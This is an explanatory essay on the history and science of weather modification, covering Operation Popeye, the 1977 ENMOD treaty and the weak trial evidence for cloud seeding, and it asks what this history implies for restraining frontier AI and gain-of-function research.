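# Did a treaty stop weather control? Past attempts to halt a technology and what they show about slowing AI and biological research

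## Weather modification and the question it raises

Weather modification is the deliberate attempt to change local weather, for example by adding rain or snow, suppressing hail or weakening storms. Nearly all of it is cloud seeding, according to *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Operators release particles, usually silver iodide, dry ice or salt, into clouds to make them produce rain or snow. Governments had larger ambitions from the 1940s to the 1970s, when American and Soviet scientists discussed steering hurricanes, melting the Arctic ice and ruining an enemy's harvests. The United States also seeded clouds as a weapon during the Vietnam War. The ENMOD Convention, a 1977 treaty, banned military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques above a threshold of harm. Most of the ambitious research faded around the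 same time.

Some writers cite this history as proof that governments can halt a tempting technology, and they apply the lesson to artificial intelligence (AI) and dangerous biological research. Others reply that there was never much weather control to halt. The disagreement starts with how seeding affects clouds.

### How cloud seeding works

Water droplets in a cloud can stay liquid below 0°C, and meteorologists call such water "supercooled". Pure water with nothing to freeze onto stays liquid down to about −38°C. In most clouds, freezing starts on a solid particle, called an ice nucleus, whose surface helps water molecules arrange themselves into ice. Natural particles that can do this are plentiful only in clouds colder than roughly −10°C. A slightly warmer cloud may therefore hold a lot of supercooled water but drop very little snow, and cloud seeding is meant to supply the missing nuclei.

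A few ice crystals are enough to start a larger change, because vapour settles on ice at a lower pressure than it needs to condense on liquid water. When the vapour pressure in the cloud lies between those two pressures, vapour collects on the crystals while the droplets evaporate and replace it. The crystals grow until they are heavy enough to fall as snow or, if they melt on the way, as rain.

In *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth*, Ramelli, Henneberger and colleagues (2024) describe seeding a real cloud. They flew a drone carrying a burning flare of ice-forming particles through supercooled winter cloud over the Swiss Plateau, at about −5°C, and took measurements two and three kilometres downwind. The cloud had held almost no ice. As the plume passed, they counted up to 2,000 crystals per litre, the droplets thinned out, and for short periods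 the liquid water disappeared. Crystals that had grown for about nine minutes were on average a third longer than those that had grown for between six and seven. After the plume had passed, the cloud returned to its earlier state. The basic mechanism is therefore real, but turning one patch of cloud to ice is still far from delivering useful rain to a valley.

Silver iodide starts ice growth at about −4°C. The usual explanation is that the spacing of atoms in its crystals matches that of ice to within 2 percent, so ice can continue the pattern. Hütner, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Surface reconstructions govern ice nucleation on silver iodide*, showed that this cannot be the full explanation. A silver iodide crystal has one face that ends in silver atoms and an opposite face that ends in iodine. Both are electrically unstable, so their atoms rearrange. In a vacuum chamber, the silver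 face lost one atom in four but kept its hexagonal pattern, and a continuous sheet of ice formed on it. The iodine face took on a rectangular pattern and gathered only scattered clumps of ice. The role of this rearrangement is still unsettled, because *Surface Structure of Polar Silver Iodide (0001) in Various Liquids* (2026) reports no sign of it when the crystal is in liquid.

Dry ice, or frozen carbon dioxide, works by cold alone, so any very cold object will do, even a needle dipped in liquid air, as Time magazine explained in *Weather or Not*. A falling pellet chills the air beside it to below about −39°C, where droplets can no longer stay liquid, and crystals form without any nucleus. According to the patent *Method of crystal formation and precipitation*, freezing gives off enough heat to warm the edge of the new ice by as much as 0.8°C, and the warmed air rises and spreads the crystals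 through the cloud. Pellets have to fall through the cloud itself, whereas silver iodide smoke can drift up from burners on a mountainside and stays in the air much longer.

This method does not work in a cloud that is warmer than freezing throughout, because the cloud contains no supercooled water. Operators instead use salt particles, which attract water and help the cloud's tiny droplets collide and merge into drops big enough to reach the ground. Both methods need a suitable cloud to begin with. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), whose review GAO summarises, considers the chain of events in winter mountain clouds reasonably well understood but sees substantial uncertainty about warm-season clouds.

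### From a home freezer to climatic warfare

Modern cloud seeding began by accident. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at the General Electric laboratory in Schenectady, New York, was using a home freezer as a cloud chamber and dropped in some dry ice to cool it. His breath immediately turned into millions of ice crystals. Within a month his colleague Bernard Vonnegut had found that silver iodide smoke had the same effect, as James Fleming recounts in *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* (2006). Schaefer was already planning to seed real clouds from an aeroplane, and his paper *The Production of Ice Crystals in a Cloud of Supercooled Water Droplets* (1946) called this practical and economically feasible. That November he scattered a few pounds of dry ice over the Berkshire hills in Massachusetts. Snow fell about 2,000 feet from the cloud before evaporating in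 the dry air below. Irving Langmuir, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist who led the group, telephoned the *New York Times* before Schaefer had landed.

General Electric was keen on the science but feared lawsuits, since a company that claimed to make rain could be held liable for floods. The armed forces took over the flying. Project Cirrus, a research programme under contract to the Army Signal Corps, ran from February 1947 to September 1952. According to Kristine Harper's *Make It Rain* (2017), officers wanted to use it to open holes in the cloud over airfields and targets, put mud and snow on enemy supply routes, and damage harvests. The US Weather Bureau began seeding trials in 1948, more or less under pressure from Congress. Private seeders sold their services to farmers and water districts and soon covered nearly a tenth of the country's land. In 1958 Congress voted money for expanded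 rainmaking research, and the Soviet Union was also running large experiments.

People expected far more from weather control than it had achieved. General George Kenney of the Strategic Air Command predicted that the first nation to plot air masses accurately and control precipitation "will dominate the globe". Howard Orville, President Eisenhower's adviser on weather control, described possible weather weapons in *Weather Made to Order*, a 1954 article in Collier's. Aircraft would release balloons of seeding crystals into the jet stream, and the balloons would burst over enemy territory far downwind. Other seeding might make clouds drop their rain before they reached the enemy's farms.

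The most far-reaching forecast came from John von Neumann, a mathematician and computing pioneer who sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, in *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in Fortune in June 1955. He was less interested in rainmaking than in changing how much of the sun's heat the earth retains, which he thought small interventions could do. Spreading a thin layer of coloured matter on polar ice would make it absorb more sunlight and melt, at a cost comparable to building a railway system. The hard part was predicting the consequences, which he believed atmospheric science would soon be able to do. He expected such intervention "in a few decades" and warned that the knowledge behind even the most constructive schemes would also serve "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined".

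He did not think a ban would help, and wrote of climate control that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". He argued that useful and harmful techniques are so closely linked that any attempt to separate them would fail within a decade. A ban would also have to hold everywhere, because a country that cheated would gain a military advantage. But he thought an authority strong enough to enforce it worldwide could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts. He added that prohibiting invention went against the spirit of the industrial age.

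Meteorologists were much less excited. Harper notes that famous believers such as von Neumann, Langmuir and the bomb physicist Edward Teller came from other fields, while weather scientists in the early 1950s still struggled to make a good forecast 36 hours ahead. *Weather Control as a Cold War Weapon*, in Smithsonian Magazine, quotes a 1964 report in which the US National Research Council judged large-scale operational programmes premature.

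The US Air Force secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route, from 1967 to 1972, and a newspaper columnist exposed the operation in 1971. The US government cut its weather-modification budget sharply between 1972 and 1975, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in *Climate Modification Schemes*. Governments signed the ENMOD Convention in May 1977, and it entered into force in October 1978. According to Fleming, federal money for applied work dried up from 1979. Project STORMFURY, the federal attempt to weaken hurricanes by seeding, ended in the 1980s. In 2015 the WMO reported active weather-modification programmes in at least 50 countries, and in 2024 GAO found cloud seeding under way in at least nine US states.

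### What "stopped" can mean

Those last two figures sit badly with the claim that weather modification stopped. The word covers four activities that had quite different fates.

Hostile use, meaning seeding clouds to harm an enemy, is the only one of the four that the treaty prohibits. The United States gave it up in Southeast Asia in 1972. Military research is the study of what such weapons might do. According to AIP, the Pentagon's research agency paid for secret computer studies of climate modification around 1970, and civilian funders took over the work after a few years. Military interest continued after the treaty, and a 1996 US Air Force study proposed to "own the weather" by 2025.

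Civilian research shrank but did not disappear. US federal agencies have given it little direct support since the early 2000s, but the National Science Foundation paid for a field experiment in Idaho in 2017, and Japan and Australia are now studying whether they can suppress tropical cyclones. Routine cloud seeding to increase water supply or reduce hail continued throughout. China, which has the largest programme, announced in 2020 that it aimed to be able to modify the weather over half its territory by 2025.

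People who say that weather control stopped may mean its use in Vietnam, hurricane steering or federal research grants, and evidence that one of these ended is poor evidence that another did. The field's grandest ambition, to control storms and climates for war or profit, is the part most likely to have ended.

### Counterfactuals, in clouds and in treaties

In October 1947 Langmuir's team and the US military seeded a hurricane off the Atlantic coast, hoping to deflect it. The storm turned, came ashore and devastated Savannah, Georgia. Langmuir continued to claim that he could control hurricanes. According to the Science History Institute, later analysis attributed the turn to natural winds, which would have brought the hurricane to Savannah anyway.

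An intervention such as cloud seeding deserves credit only for the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Seeding researchers have always had trouble measuring that difference, because nobody can observe the same cloud both seeded and unseeded. In 1948 the Weather Bureau tried to get around this problem by placing 55 recording stations across 160 square miles of Ohio and tracking the natural rain nearby. Seeded clouds there never produced rain unless rain was also falling naturally within thirty miles.

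It is just as hard to tell whether a treaty worked. Governments banned weather warfare in 1977, and the climatic warfare that von Neumann foresaw did not arrive. Like Langmuir's hurricane, that sequence alone is weak evidence of cause and effect. States might have wanted such weapons badly and held back because of the treaty. They might equally have concluded that the weapons did not work, or that bombs did the job better. Even a ban on something impossible would have perfect compliance. It would also be a mistake to assume that a ban failed because the activity continued, since the ban may have kept it below the level it would otherwise have reached.

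Nobody can rerun the 1970s without the treaty, but three comparisons can help show whether it stopped weather control. If funding and interest fell before governments signed, the signing did not cause the decline, although the public anger that led to the treaty might have. If peaceful projects, which the treaty allowed, declined as fast as military ones, something broader than the treaty was responsible. If programmes thrived in some countries and ended in others under the same treaty, the explanation probably lies in those countries.

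### Two disputes

One dispute is over what ended the ambitious programmes. On one view, public revulsion at the cloud seeding in Vietnam, a new distrust of meddling with nature, and finally a treaty stopped work that governments would otherwise have pursued. The rival view is that the trials never gave convincing results and the money went elsewhere.

Weather modification is an example of restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or use a technology that some actor has reason to want, only if the actors believed at the time that it could work. A government shows restraint if it gives up a weapon it wrongly expects to work, but not if it gives up because twenty years of trials were disappointing. Von Neumann predicted that climate control would become possible and that people would then use it. If the first prediction was wrong, the second was never tested.

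The other dispute is whether the answer applies to present technologies, namely frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties and in the disputed cases could make a pathogen more dangerous). Like weather control, both are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge has helpful and harmful applications. They may differ from weather control in how well they work and in how much of the benefit goes to whoever pays, since rain also falls on the neighbours. The two disputes are partly independent. Governments might refuse to give up a technology that was already making them richer or stronger, even if the treaty did end weather control. Bans on weapons that plainly work could also have held if the treaty did nothing.

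## The view that a treaty and public opposition ended weather control

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies whether governments can hold back dangerous technologies, counts weather control among the technologies that states have given up. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he wrote that "treaties led to the end of Vietnam-era weather control programs".

A fuller version of this view gives the treaty less credit. On this account, Americans learned in the early 1970s that their air force had been making rain over Southeast Asia, and Congress and leading scientists were appalled. Farmers and flood victims were already fighting cloud seeding at home. The ENMOD Convention then turned the opposition into law. The claim that the government was restrained requires evidence that someone in it wanted the weapon and expected it to work. Most of that evidence comes from Operation Popeye,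 the seeding programme over the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

### Operation Popeye

In March 1974 the Defense Department described Popeye to senators in a closed session. The transcript, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974), is still the main public source on the programme. Much of the trail ran along unpaved roads in Laos, which the summer monsoon turned to mud every year. Planners wanted to lengthen the rainy season so that the mud would arrive earlier and last longer, and they hoped the extra rain would also cause landslides and wash out river crossings.

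Crews dropped flares of silver iodide and lead iodide into the rising core of a tall cloud. This made water in the core freeze, which released heat, so the air rose faster and drew in more moist air from below. The part of the cloud above the freezing level usually doubled in volume within three to five minutes, and the cloud then collapsed into a shower. The effect normally lasted about half an hour. In ideal conditions, continuous seeding might join several clouds into a storm 20 miles across.

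The Pentagon's research and engineering office proposed the scheme in 1966. That October, specialists from a naval weapons station at China Lake, California, supervised 56 trial seedings over Laos and reported that more than 85 percent of the clouds had reacted favourably. The US commander in the Pacific concluded that the Pentagon had a "valuable tactical weapon". According to Harper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a much larger operation as soon as possible, and President Johnson approved one.

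Flights began on 20 March 1967 and continued through each monsoon season until 5 July 1972. Five aircraft based in Thailand flew the missions in rotation, and their crews logged them as ordinary reconnaissance. They flew 2,602 sorties and used 47,409 flares, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. Most of the target area was in Laos, but it also included parts of North Vietnam until November 1968, a small area of South Vietnam and, in 1972, part of Cambodia.

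The yearly figures help the case for restraint, because they make it hard to argue that the military had already lost interest when the public found out. Flights peaked at 734 in 1968, but the number of flares, after a dip in 1970, reached its highest level, 11,288, in 1971, the programme's last full year.

The results were much less clear. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had raised rainfall in limited areas by up to 30 percent, but it based the figure partly on theory because there were too few weather stations. Officers also showed the senators traffic counts from sensors along the trail, which detected more than 9,000 enemy movements a week in early April 1971 and fewer than 900 a week by the end of June. The monsoon alone would have caused much of that fall. One of the two sharpest weekly drops in June came during the month's heaviest seeding, and the other during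 a typhoon. The briefing officer called the programme's results "limited and unverifiable".

The air force kept flying for more than five years, which suggests that it still wanted the weapon despite disappointing results. But the low cost weakens that inference. The aircraft were already in the region for other work, and at $3.6 million a year the programme could continue even if the air force expected little from it.

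### Secrecy and exposure

Johnson's advisers expected trouble if the seeding became public. Donald Hornig, his science adviser, warned in 1967 that critics would accuse the United States of opening a Pandora's box, and that meteorologists at home and abroad would be revolted. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, thought a flat denial might hold for about a year. He still recommended extending the seeding to the basin of the Song Ca, a river in North Vietnam, although the plan might destroy about a tenth of the country's rice. He argued that flooding supply routes was more humane than bombing them. According to Harper, the target area grew to include the basin that July. Fear of a public reaction did not stop the programme, though it probably explains much of the secrecy.

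The secrecy was unusual even for wartime. About 1,400 people, most of them in the military, received clearance over six years. Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, was not cleared and first read about the rainmaking in a newspaper. The government's arms control agency did not know about it either. When a National Security Council panel tried to draft a policy on weather modification in 1972, the Defense Department refused to tell it what was happening in Southeast Asia. Only four members of Congress, all committee chairmen, knew about the operation.

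The syndicated columnist Jack Anderson broke the story in the Washington Post on 18 March 1971. The Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war, confirmed it a few months later. The Texas Observer (1972) found a March 1967 entry in the Papers that proposed using "Operation Pop Eye to reduce trafficability along infiltration routes". In April 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that "we have never engaged in that type of activity over North Vietnam". Seymour Hersh published a full account in the New York Times on 3 July 1972, and the last seeding mission took place two days later.

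Laird corrected himself in January 1974, writing to the committee that he had just learned of flights over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968, before he took office. The Defense Department insisted on keeping even this letter secret. Claiborne Pell, the Rhode Island senator who led the inquiry, pressed officials to declassify everything, and the committee published the letter and the briefing on 19 May 1974.

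Pell worried less about the rainmaking than about what might follow it. He asked the officers whether someone would learn to aim a hurricane or set off an earthquake. They told him the Pentagon was not working on anything like that.

### From a Senate resolution to a treaty

Pell held his first hearing on a ban in July 1972, the month Operation Popeye ended. Administration witnesses said the United States would not use climate modification for hostile purposes, even if such techniques became available. This promise committed the United States to little, because nobody yet knew how to change a climate on purpose, and it did not cover weather, which the air force had been trying to change until that month.

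The National Academy of Sciences' committee on atmospheric sciences had already urged the government in 1971 to propose a United Nations resolution reserving weather modification for peaceful purposes. Fleming records that Philip Handler, the academy's president, wrote to Pell in July 1972 that it was "grotesquely immoral" to turn such knowledge into a weapon. That November the North Atlantic Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries, recommended a treaty.

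The Senate followed on 11 July 1973 with a resolution asking the government to negotiate a treaty. Pell remembered the vote as more than 80 to about 10. The draft treaty in the resolution would have banned the use in war of any technique for changing rain, hail, fog, storms, climate or ocean currents, or for triggering earthquakes. It would also have banned research aimed at such weapons.

The resolution did not bind the president, and nothing visible happened for six months. Pell blamed the armed services, which he said opposed any policy at all to keep their options open. He had seen something similar at the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm in 1972. A draft recommendation would have obliged governments to tell one another about activities that might affect the weather or environment, and the Defense Department's representative pressed for the words "whenever feasible".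 This resistance is some of the best evidence that opposition mattered, because it suggests that the Pentagon was not ready to give up weather modification on its own.

Diplomacy sped up after the Popeye transcript came out. On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a joint statement in Moscow. They called for "the most effective measures possible" against the dangers of military environmental modification and promised talks within the year. On 7 August the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the UN General Assembly to take up a ban. Fleming thinks the Soviet government took advantage of Watergate and the exposure of American cloud seeding to embarrass Washington.

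Members of the House of Representatives were also pressing for a treaty, and one resolution had 56 supporters by September. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Weather Modification as a Weapon of War* (1974) contains the most careful argument for a ban from these years, by Edith Brown Weiss of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. She argued that, whether or not the weapon was powerful, if states might be using it against one another, any country with a bad drought could suspect its neighbour, and the neighbour might be unable to prove its innocence. Such suspicion could wreck the international cooperation that weather forecasting relied on. A state that used weather modification would also encourage others to copy it, since cloud seeding was cheap and widely available.

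The Moscow statement named climate modification but not weather modification. Weiss feared that the two superpowers would outlaw techniques that neither planned to use, which would make cloud seeding in war look legitimate.

Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who testified to Pell's committee, thought by contrast that the Senate's draft went too far. He saw little sense in forbidding an army to clear fog from a runway or make a battlefield muddy while still allowing it to use high explosives. He also doubted that states would keep such a promise in a major war.

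In August 1975 the American and Soviet delegations to the disarmament conference in Geneva presented identical drafts of a convention. After more than a year of bargaining, the General Assembly approved the text on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. The convention was narrower than the Senate had wanted, since it covered only harm above a threshold and did not restrict research. It entered into force when Laos, where the Americans had done most of their seeding, became the twentieth country to ratify it.

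### Opposition at home

A ban on hostile use cannot by itself explain why civilian projects also shrank. Supporters of this view explain that decline by pointing to a series of domestic disputes that began long before the Vietnam War.

New York City hired a rainmaker around 1950 to fill its reservoirs in the Catskill mountains, and by 1951 it faced 169 claims totaling more than $2 million for flooding and other damage. City officials at first boasted that the seeding worked, but after people sued, the city commissioned a survey to show that it had not. The claimants received no money, but they won a permanent injunction and the city stopped seeding.

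Elsewhere, communities downwind of a seeding project hired lawyers to argue that somebody had stolen rain that would otherwise have fallen on them, according to AIP. In 1958 ranchers in west Texas won an injunction against a company that was seeding hail clouds above their land. Such disputes could arise even if seeding did not work, because people who believed the seeders' advertising had reason to fear them. In court, a seeder's best defence was often to say that the treatment had done nothing.

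The Congressional Research Service's *Weather Modification* (1978) names the Tri-State Natural Weather Association and Citizens for the Preservation of Natural Resources among the groups that fought seeding projects. In the mid-1960s, farmers in and around Maryland and Pennsylvania blamed a drought on fruit growers who were seeding clouds to prevent hail. Maryland banned weather modification for several years, and Pennsylvania introduced licences and let counties keep seeders out. Harper concludes that individual states did far more than the federal government to bring commercial seeders under control.

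The worst single event was a flash flood on 9 June 1972, less than a month before Hersh's article. It killed 238 people in and around Rapid City, South Dakota, after a federally funded team had seeded clouds nearby that day. Survivors brought a class action against the government. The project had been meant to make rain, so whether the seeding had contributed to the flood mattered little politically. People were angry elsewhere too, and someone shot at a cloud-seeding aircraft.

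Congress also passed two laws on weather modification. A December 1971 law required anyone who tried to change the weather to report it to the Commerce Department, and the National Weather Modification Policy Act of October 1976 ordered a study of what federal policy should be. Neither law is good evidence that Congress wanted to stop the work. Reporting is a light burden, and the 1976 Act, passed two months before the UN vote, shows that Congress was still looking for ways to make the technology useful. Support for the Act came partly from people who wanted more weather modification. Senator James Pearson, who had chaired hearings that February, complained in a letter to the Congressional Research Service that the government had no coordinated programme and that much more research was needed.

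In *The Rise and Fall of Weather Modification* (2001), the historian of science Chunglin Kwa traces the field's decline to a deeper cause, a change in how Americans thought about technology, nature and society. In the 1950s an engineer who proposed melting the Arctic ice could expect admiration. By the early 1970s many people saw such schemes as a kind of trespass on nature, and AIP reports that a growing number objected in principle to any meddling with natural processes, whether or not it worked.

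Kwa's explanation covers both civilian and military work, and it fits the dates of the federal budget cuts. But an explanation based on such a broad change in attitudes is hard to test. The change affected many technologies at once, and many of them kept their funding.

### The order of events

The dates do not fit Maas's claim well. The last Popeye flight took place a year before the Senate passed its resolution and nearly five years before governments signed the convention, so the treaty cannot have ended the programme.

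Public exposure is a better explanation, but the evidence for it is also incomplete. The officers who briefed Pell's committee gave the date of the last flight but not the reason the flights stopped, and Pell did not ask for one. Hersh's article appeared two days before the final mission and may have ended the programme, but the timing could also be a coincidence. American forces were leaving Vietnam in any case, and AIP describes the programme as having wound down in failure.

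Defenders of the view can reply that the public anger and the treaty belonged to one movement, so it makes little sense to ask which of them ended weather control. Much of the record supports them. Pell was already asking for a ban in 1972, and he forced the release of the Popeye record two years later. According to Moïse's *Vietnam War Bibliography* (2003), Pell's committee reprinted the Popeye transcript with its October 1978 hearing on the finished treaty. AIP treats the convention as the culmination of the protests. Harper writes that the outrage dampened the government's attempts to use weather control as a military tool, and that the armed services' unclassified research budget for it had fallen to zero by fiscal year 1978, which began about five months after the treaty was signed.

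If this reply is right, the treaty's role was to make weather control harder to restart. It is uncertain how much a treaty was needed for that. Seeding over North Vietnam had stopped once before, on 1 November 1968, when Johnson halted the bombing there. The bombing later resumed, but the seeding did not, even though no treaty prohibited it.

The reply also changes the claim, since public opposition now gets most of the credit and the treaty is the legal form that opposition took. It still holds only if the Pentagon wanted the weapon enough to use it again in a later war. Doolin, at least, had no moral objection. He told Pell that he would rather an enemy stopped him with a rainstorm than with bombs, and that he considered rainmaking quite humane, if it worked. But from what he had seen, he was not convinced that Popeye had had more than a marginal effect.

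## The view that weather control faded because it worked poorly and paid little

Others shared Doolin's doubt that seeding did much. On the rival view, governments and customers lost interest in weather control because trials kept failing to show a useful effect and because whoever paid for seeding captured little of the benefit. According to GAO, inconclusive results had led the US government to cut research funding by the 1980s. Geerts and Rauber (2022), in *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation*, likewise attributed three stagnant decades of American research to scientists' inability to show that seeding added rain or snow. Neither explanation gives the treaty a role, and if they are right, weather control did not decline because governments chose to restrain it.

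### Why a small effect is hard to detect

Researchers can repeatedly turn an even layer of supercooled cloud to ice. But the clouds in the first demonstrations held so little water that they would have given almost no rain even if all of it had reached the ground, according to *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US science academies. The deep clouds that bring useful rain differ greatly from one another, so researchers use randomised trials. They choose at random which suitable storms to seed, measure the rain from all of them and compare the averages for seeded and unseeded storms.

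A worked example shows how many storms this can take. Suppose that storms over a valley bring 10 millimetres of rain on average, and that seeding adds 10 percent, or 1 millimetre. Rainfall is very uneven, with many small falls and a few large ones that supply most of the water. So suppose also that the standard deviation, which measures how far individual storms typically stray from the average, is 10 millimetres. If researchers seed n storms and leave another n alone, chance will typically separate the two averages by about

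10 × √(2/n) millimetres.

With 50 storms in each group, the typical chance difference is 2 millimetres, twice the 1-millimetre effect being tested. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that test, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference. If n is the number of storms in each group, solving 1 = 2.8 × 10 × √(2/n) gives about 1,570, or more than 3,100 storms in all. In a place with 20 suitable storms a year, the trial would take over 150 years.

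Researchers can shorten such an experiment by measuring rain in a similar, unseeded area nearby. If rainfall there accounts for 64 percent of the variation in the target area, they need 64 percent fewer storms, or about 1,130. The size of the effect matters even more. If seeding increased rainfall by 20 percent instead of 10, researchers would need a quarter as many storms, but if it increased rainfall by only 5 percent, they would need four times as many.

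Small trials can also mislead. With 50 storms in each group, a difference in rainfall is statistically significant only if it reaches about 4 millimetres, or 40 percent of normal rainfall. A trial of that size would nearly always miss a true increase of 10 percent, and any significant increase it did find would be at least four times the true one. A weak technique can therefore produce a few promising early results that later trials fail to repeat.

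### Trials of rain and snow

The early American trials gave mixed results. The Weather Bureau dropped dry ice 176 times with no clear outcome. A randomised experiment that began in 1951 showed that spraying water into tropical clouds made rain start sooner. Later work suggested that spraying may also have reduced total rainfall, because the clouds had less time to gather water. In Project Whitetop, a double-blind trial in Missouri, one team seeded the clouds and another analysed the rainfall without knowing when or where the seeding had happened. Rain seemed to decrease just downwind of the seeding line and to increase much farther away. The National Research Council judged that none of the trials of this period proved that seeding worked. The trials suggested that any change would be limited to several percent.

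Official assessments also disagreed. In 1957 a presidential advisory committee reanalysed 12 commercial projects and found 14 percent more precipitation from winter storms over the mountains of the West Coast. A National Academy of Sciences panel wrote in 1964 that nobody had demonstrated a significant increase from such storms. Two years later the same panel reported about 12 percent more river flow from four long-running West Coast projects. Both increases came from reanalyses of commercial seeding, in which nobody had chosen at random which storms to seed.

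For many years the best evidence for cloud seeding seemed to come from Israel. In a trial that ran from 1961 to 1967, researchers chose at random each day whether to seed the north or the centre of the country, and they reported about 15 percent more rain. A second trial, from 1969 to 1975, found about 13 percent more in the north but an apparent decrease in the south. The Israeli cloud scientist Daniel Rosenfeld and a colleague attributed the decrease to desert dust, which may already have been helping those clouds to rain. In 1995 the American researchers Arthur Rangno and Peter Hobbs reanalysed both trials. They argued that natural differences in rainfall could explain the apparent gains, and that Israeli clouds formed ice readily without seeding.

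Israel went on seeding clouds in the north for decades before testing the technique again in Israel-4, a randomised trial that ran from 2013 to 2020. The statistician Yoav Benjamini and colleagues estimated an increase in rainfall of about 2 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. The result led Israel to give up operational seeding.

The Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project shows how badly planners could underestimate the number of cases a trial needed. Its designers assumed that seeding would increase a storm's snowfall by 15 to 20 percent, and calculated that they needed 100 to 150 cases. For each case, they randomly chose one of two neighbouring mountain ranges to seed from burners on the ground and used the other for comparison. They collected 118 cases between 2008 and 2013. The average increase was 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. According to Geerts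 and Rauber, detecting an effect that small would have taken more than 1,000 cases. A similar Australian trial collected 107 cases over five winters, and its increase also fell short of the standard its designers had set.

Because trials on that scale cost so much, researchers turned to tracking the seeding material through individual clouds. In SNOWIE, a 2017 experiment in Idaho, aircraft released silver iodide into supercooled cloud while radar and a second aircraft recorded what happened. In three cases, lines of snow appeared on the radar downwind of the seeding aircraft, where almost no natural snow was falling. Seeding for 20 minutes produced about 120,000 cubic metres of water in one case, and seeding for 24 minutes produced about 340,000 in another.

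SNOWIE is the best evidence that cloud seeding can produce snow on a mountain. It examined 18 cases of seeding from aircraft, and the effect was clear in three, when there was little natural snow to hide it. Those three cases cannot show how much seeding adds to a whole winter's precipitation, much of which may come from storms that nobody seeds.

### Hurricanes

Hurricanes were a more ambitious target, and researchers had far fewer chances to test their ideas. After Langmuir claimed to have turned a hurricane in 1947, the main American attempt to modify them was Project STORMFURY, which ran from 1962 to 1983. Its scientists wanted to weaken the eyewall, the ring of tall cloud around a hurricane's centre where the winds are strongest, by dropping silver iodide from aircraft into the clouds just outside it. Supercooled water in those clouds would freeze and release heat, making them grow into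 a new, wider ring that cut off the air feeding the old one. Air spiralling towards the centre would then stop farther out and spin more slowly, as a skater does when she extends her arms.

In August 1969 the project seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days, with a day's break between them. As the theory predicted, the strongest winds fell by about 30 percent after the first day's seeding and by roughly half as much after the second, and the storm recovered during the break. But later observations showed that unseeded hurricanes often went through the same cycle, in which a new ring formed outside the old one, the winds weakened, and the storm then recovered. In a 1985 history of the project, Hugh Willoughby and colleagues concluded that its apparent successes could have been natural changes of this kind.

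A second problem was that hurricanes contained too little supercooled water for seeding to work and already had too much natural ice, according to aircraft measurements reported by GAO. A full statistical test of hurricane seeding was also impractical, because it would have taken more than 50 years with 1970s technology, according to an estimate cited by the National Research Council. The council's *Conclusions and Recommendations* reports that even computer simulations of hurricane modification stopped in 1980.

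Failure explains the end of hurricane control better than the decline of any other part of weather modification. The proposed method relied on a mistaken assumption about what hurricanes contain, and the most impressive result had an ordinary explanation. A government could have abandoned the work for these reasons even without a treaty or public protest.

### The verdicts of 2003 and 2024

The 2003 committee concluded that "there still is no convincing scientific proof" that deliberate weather modification works. It did not dispute that seeding changes clouds, but said nobody could turn those changes into predictable amounts of rain, snow or hail on the ground. The evidence was stronger for winter clouds over mountains, and the committee regarded clearing supercooled fog as an established success.

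The committee was more critical of seeding the tall, fast-growing clouds that bring rain in warm weather. In its *Conclusions and Recommendations*, it agreed with a 2001 review by the meteorologist Bernard Silverman, who found that four decades of trials had provided neither the statistical nor the physical evidence needed to show that seeding such clouds with ice-forming particles worked. The methods he reviewed included the one used in Operation Popeye, so the air force had relied on a technique that civilian scientists still could not validate 30 years later.

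The committee also found no credible evidence that anyone could suppress hail, although farmers and insurers had paid for attempts for decades. In North Dakota, one analysis of insurance claims found 45 percent less hail damage in counties with seeding. But losses there had been falling relative to those in neighbouring parts of Montana since about 1950, and the main seeding period did not begin until 1976. The 45 percent difference may therefore reflect a decline that was already under way.

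By 2024 the evidence for winter seeding had improved, mainly because of the SNOWIE experiment. The studies that GAO reviewed estimated that seeding increased precipitation by 0 to 20 percent. The international review that GAO drew on gave no range for warm-season clouds. An analysis of seeding in North Dakota between 1977 and 2018 found an average increase of 3 percent across nine comparisons, but seven of the nine were statistically inconclusive.

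GAO also showed how percentages can exaggerate what seeding achieves. Adding 0.2 inches of rain to a storm that would have brought 0.1 inches is a 200 percent increase, while adding the same amount to a one-inch storm is a 20 percent increase. Neither percentage measures how much water reaches a reservoir, since plants use some of the rain and some evaporates.

### Who pays and who benefits

A weak effect might still have supported a large industry, because seeding was cheap. In the early 1950s American customers paid between 2 and 20 cents an acre. Operators commonly argue that seeding is worth the cost even if it adds only 1 percent. Whether they are right depends partly on appropriability, the share of a technology's benefit that goes to whoever pays for it. For rain that share is usually low, because rain also falls on the farms of neighbours who did not pay. Each farmer therefore does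 best if the neighbours pay.

A hydroelectric company has a better chance of getting its money back, because some of the extra water flows through its own dams. The Idaho Power Company, whose seeding programme made SNOWIE possible, is an example. Geerts and Rauber note that its seeding also benefits farms, fisheries, industries and cities, but only some of these users contribute to the cost. On the Colorado River, states downstream agreed in 2018 to help pay for seeding upstream. Such agreements can get beneficiaries to share the cost, but governments or large water users have to organise them.

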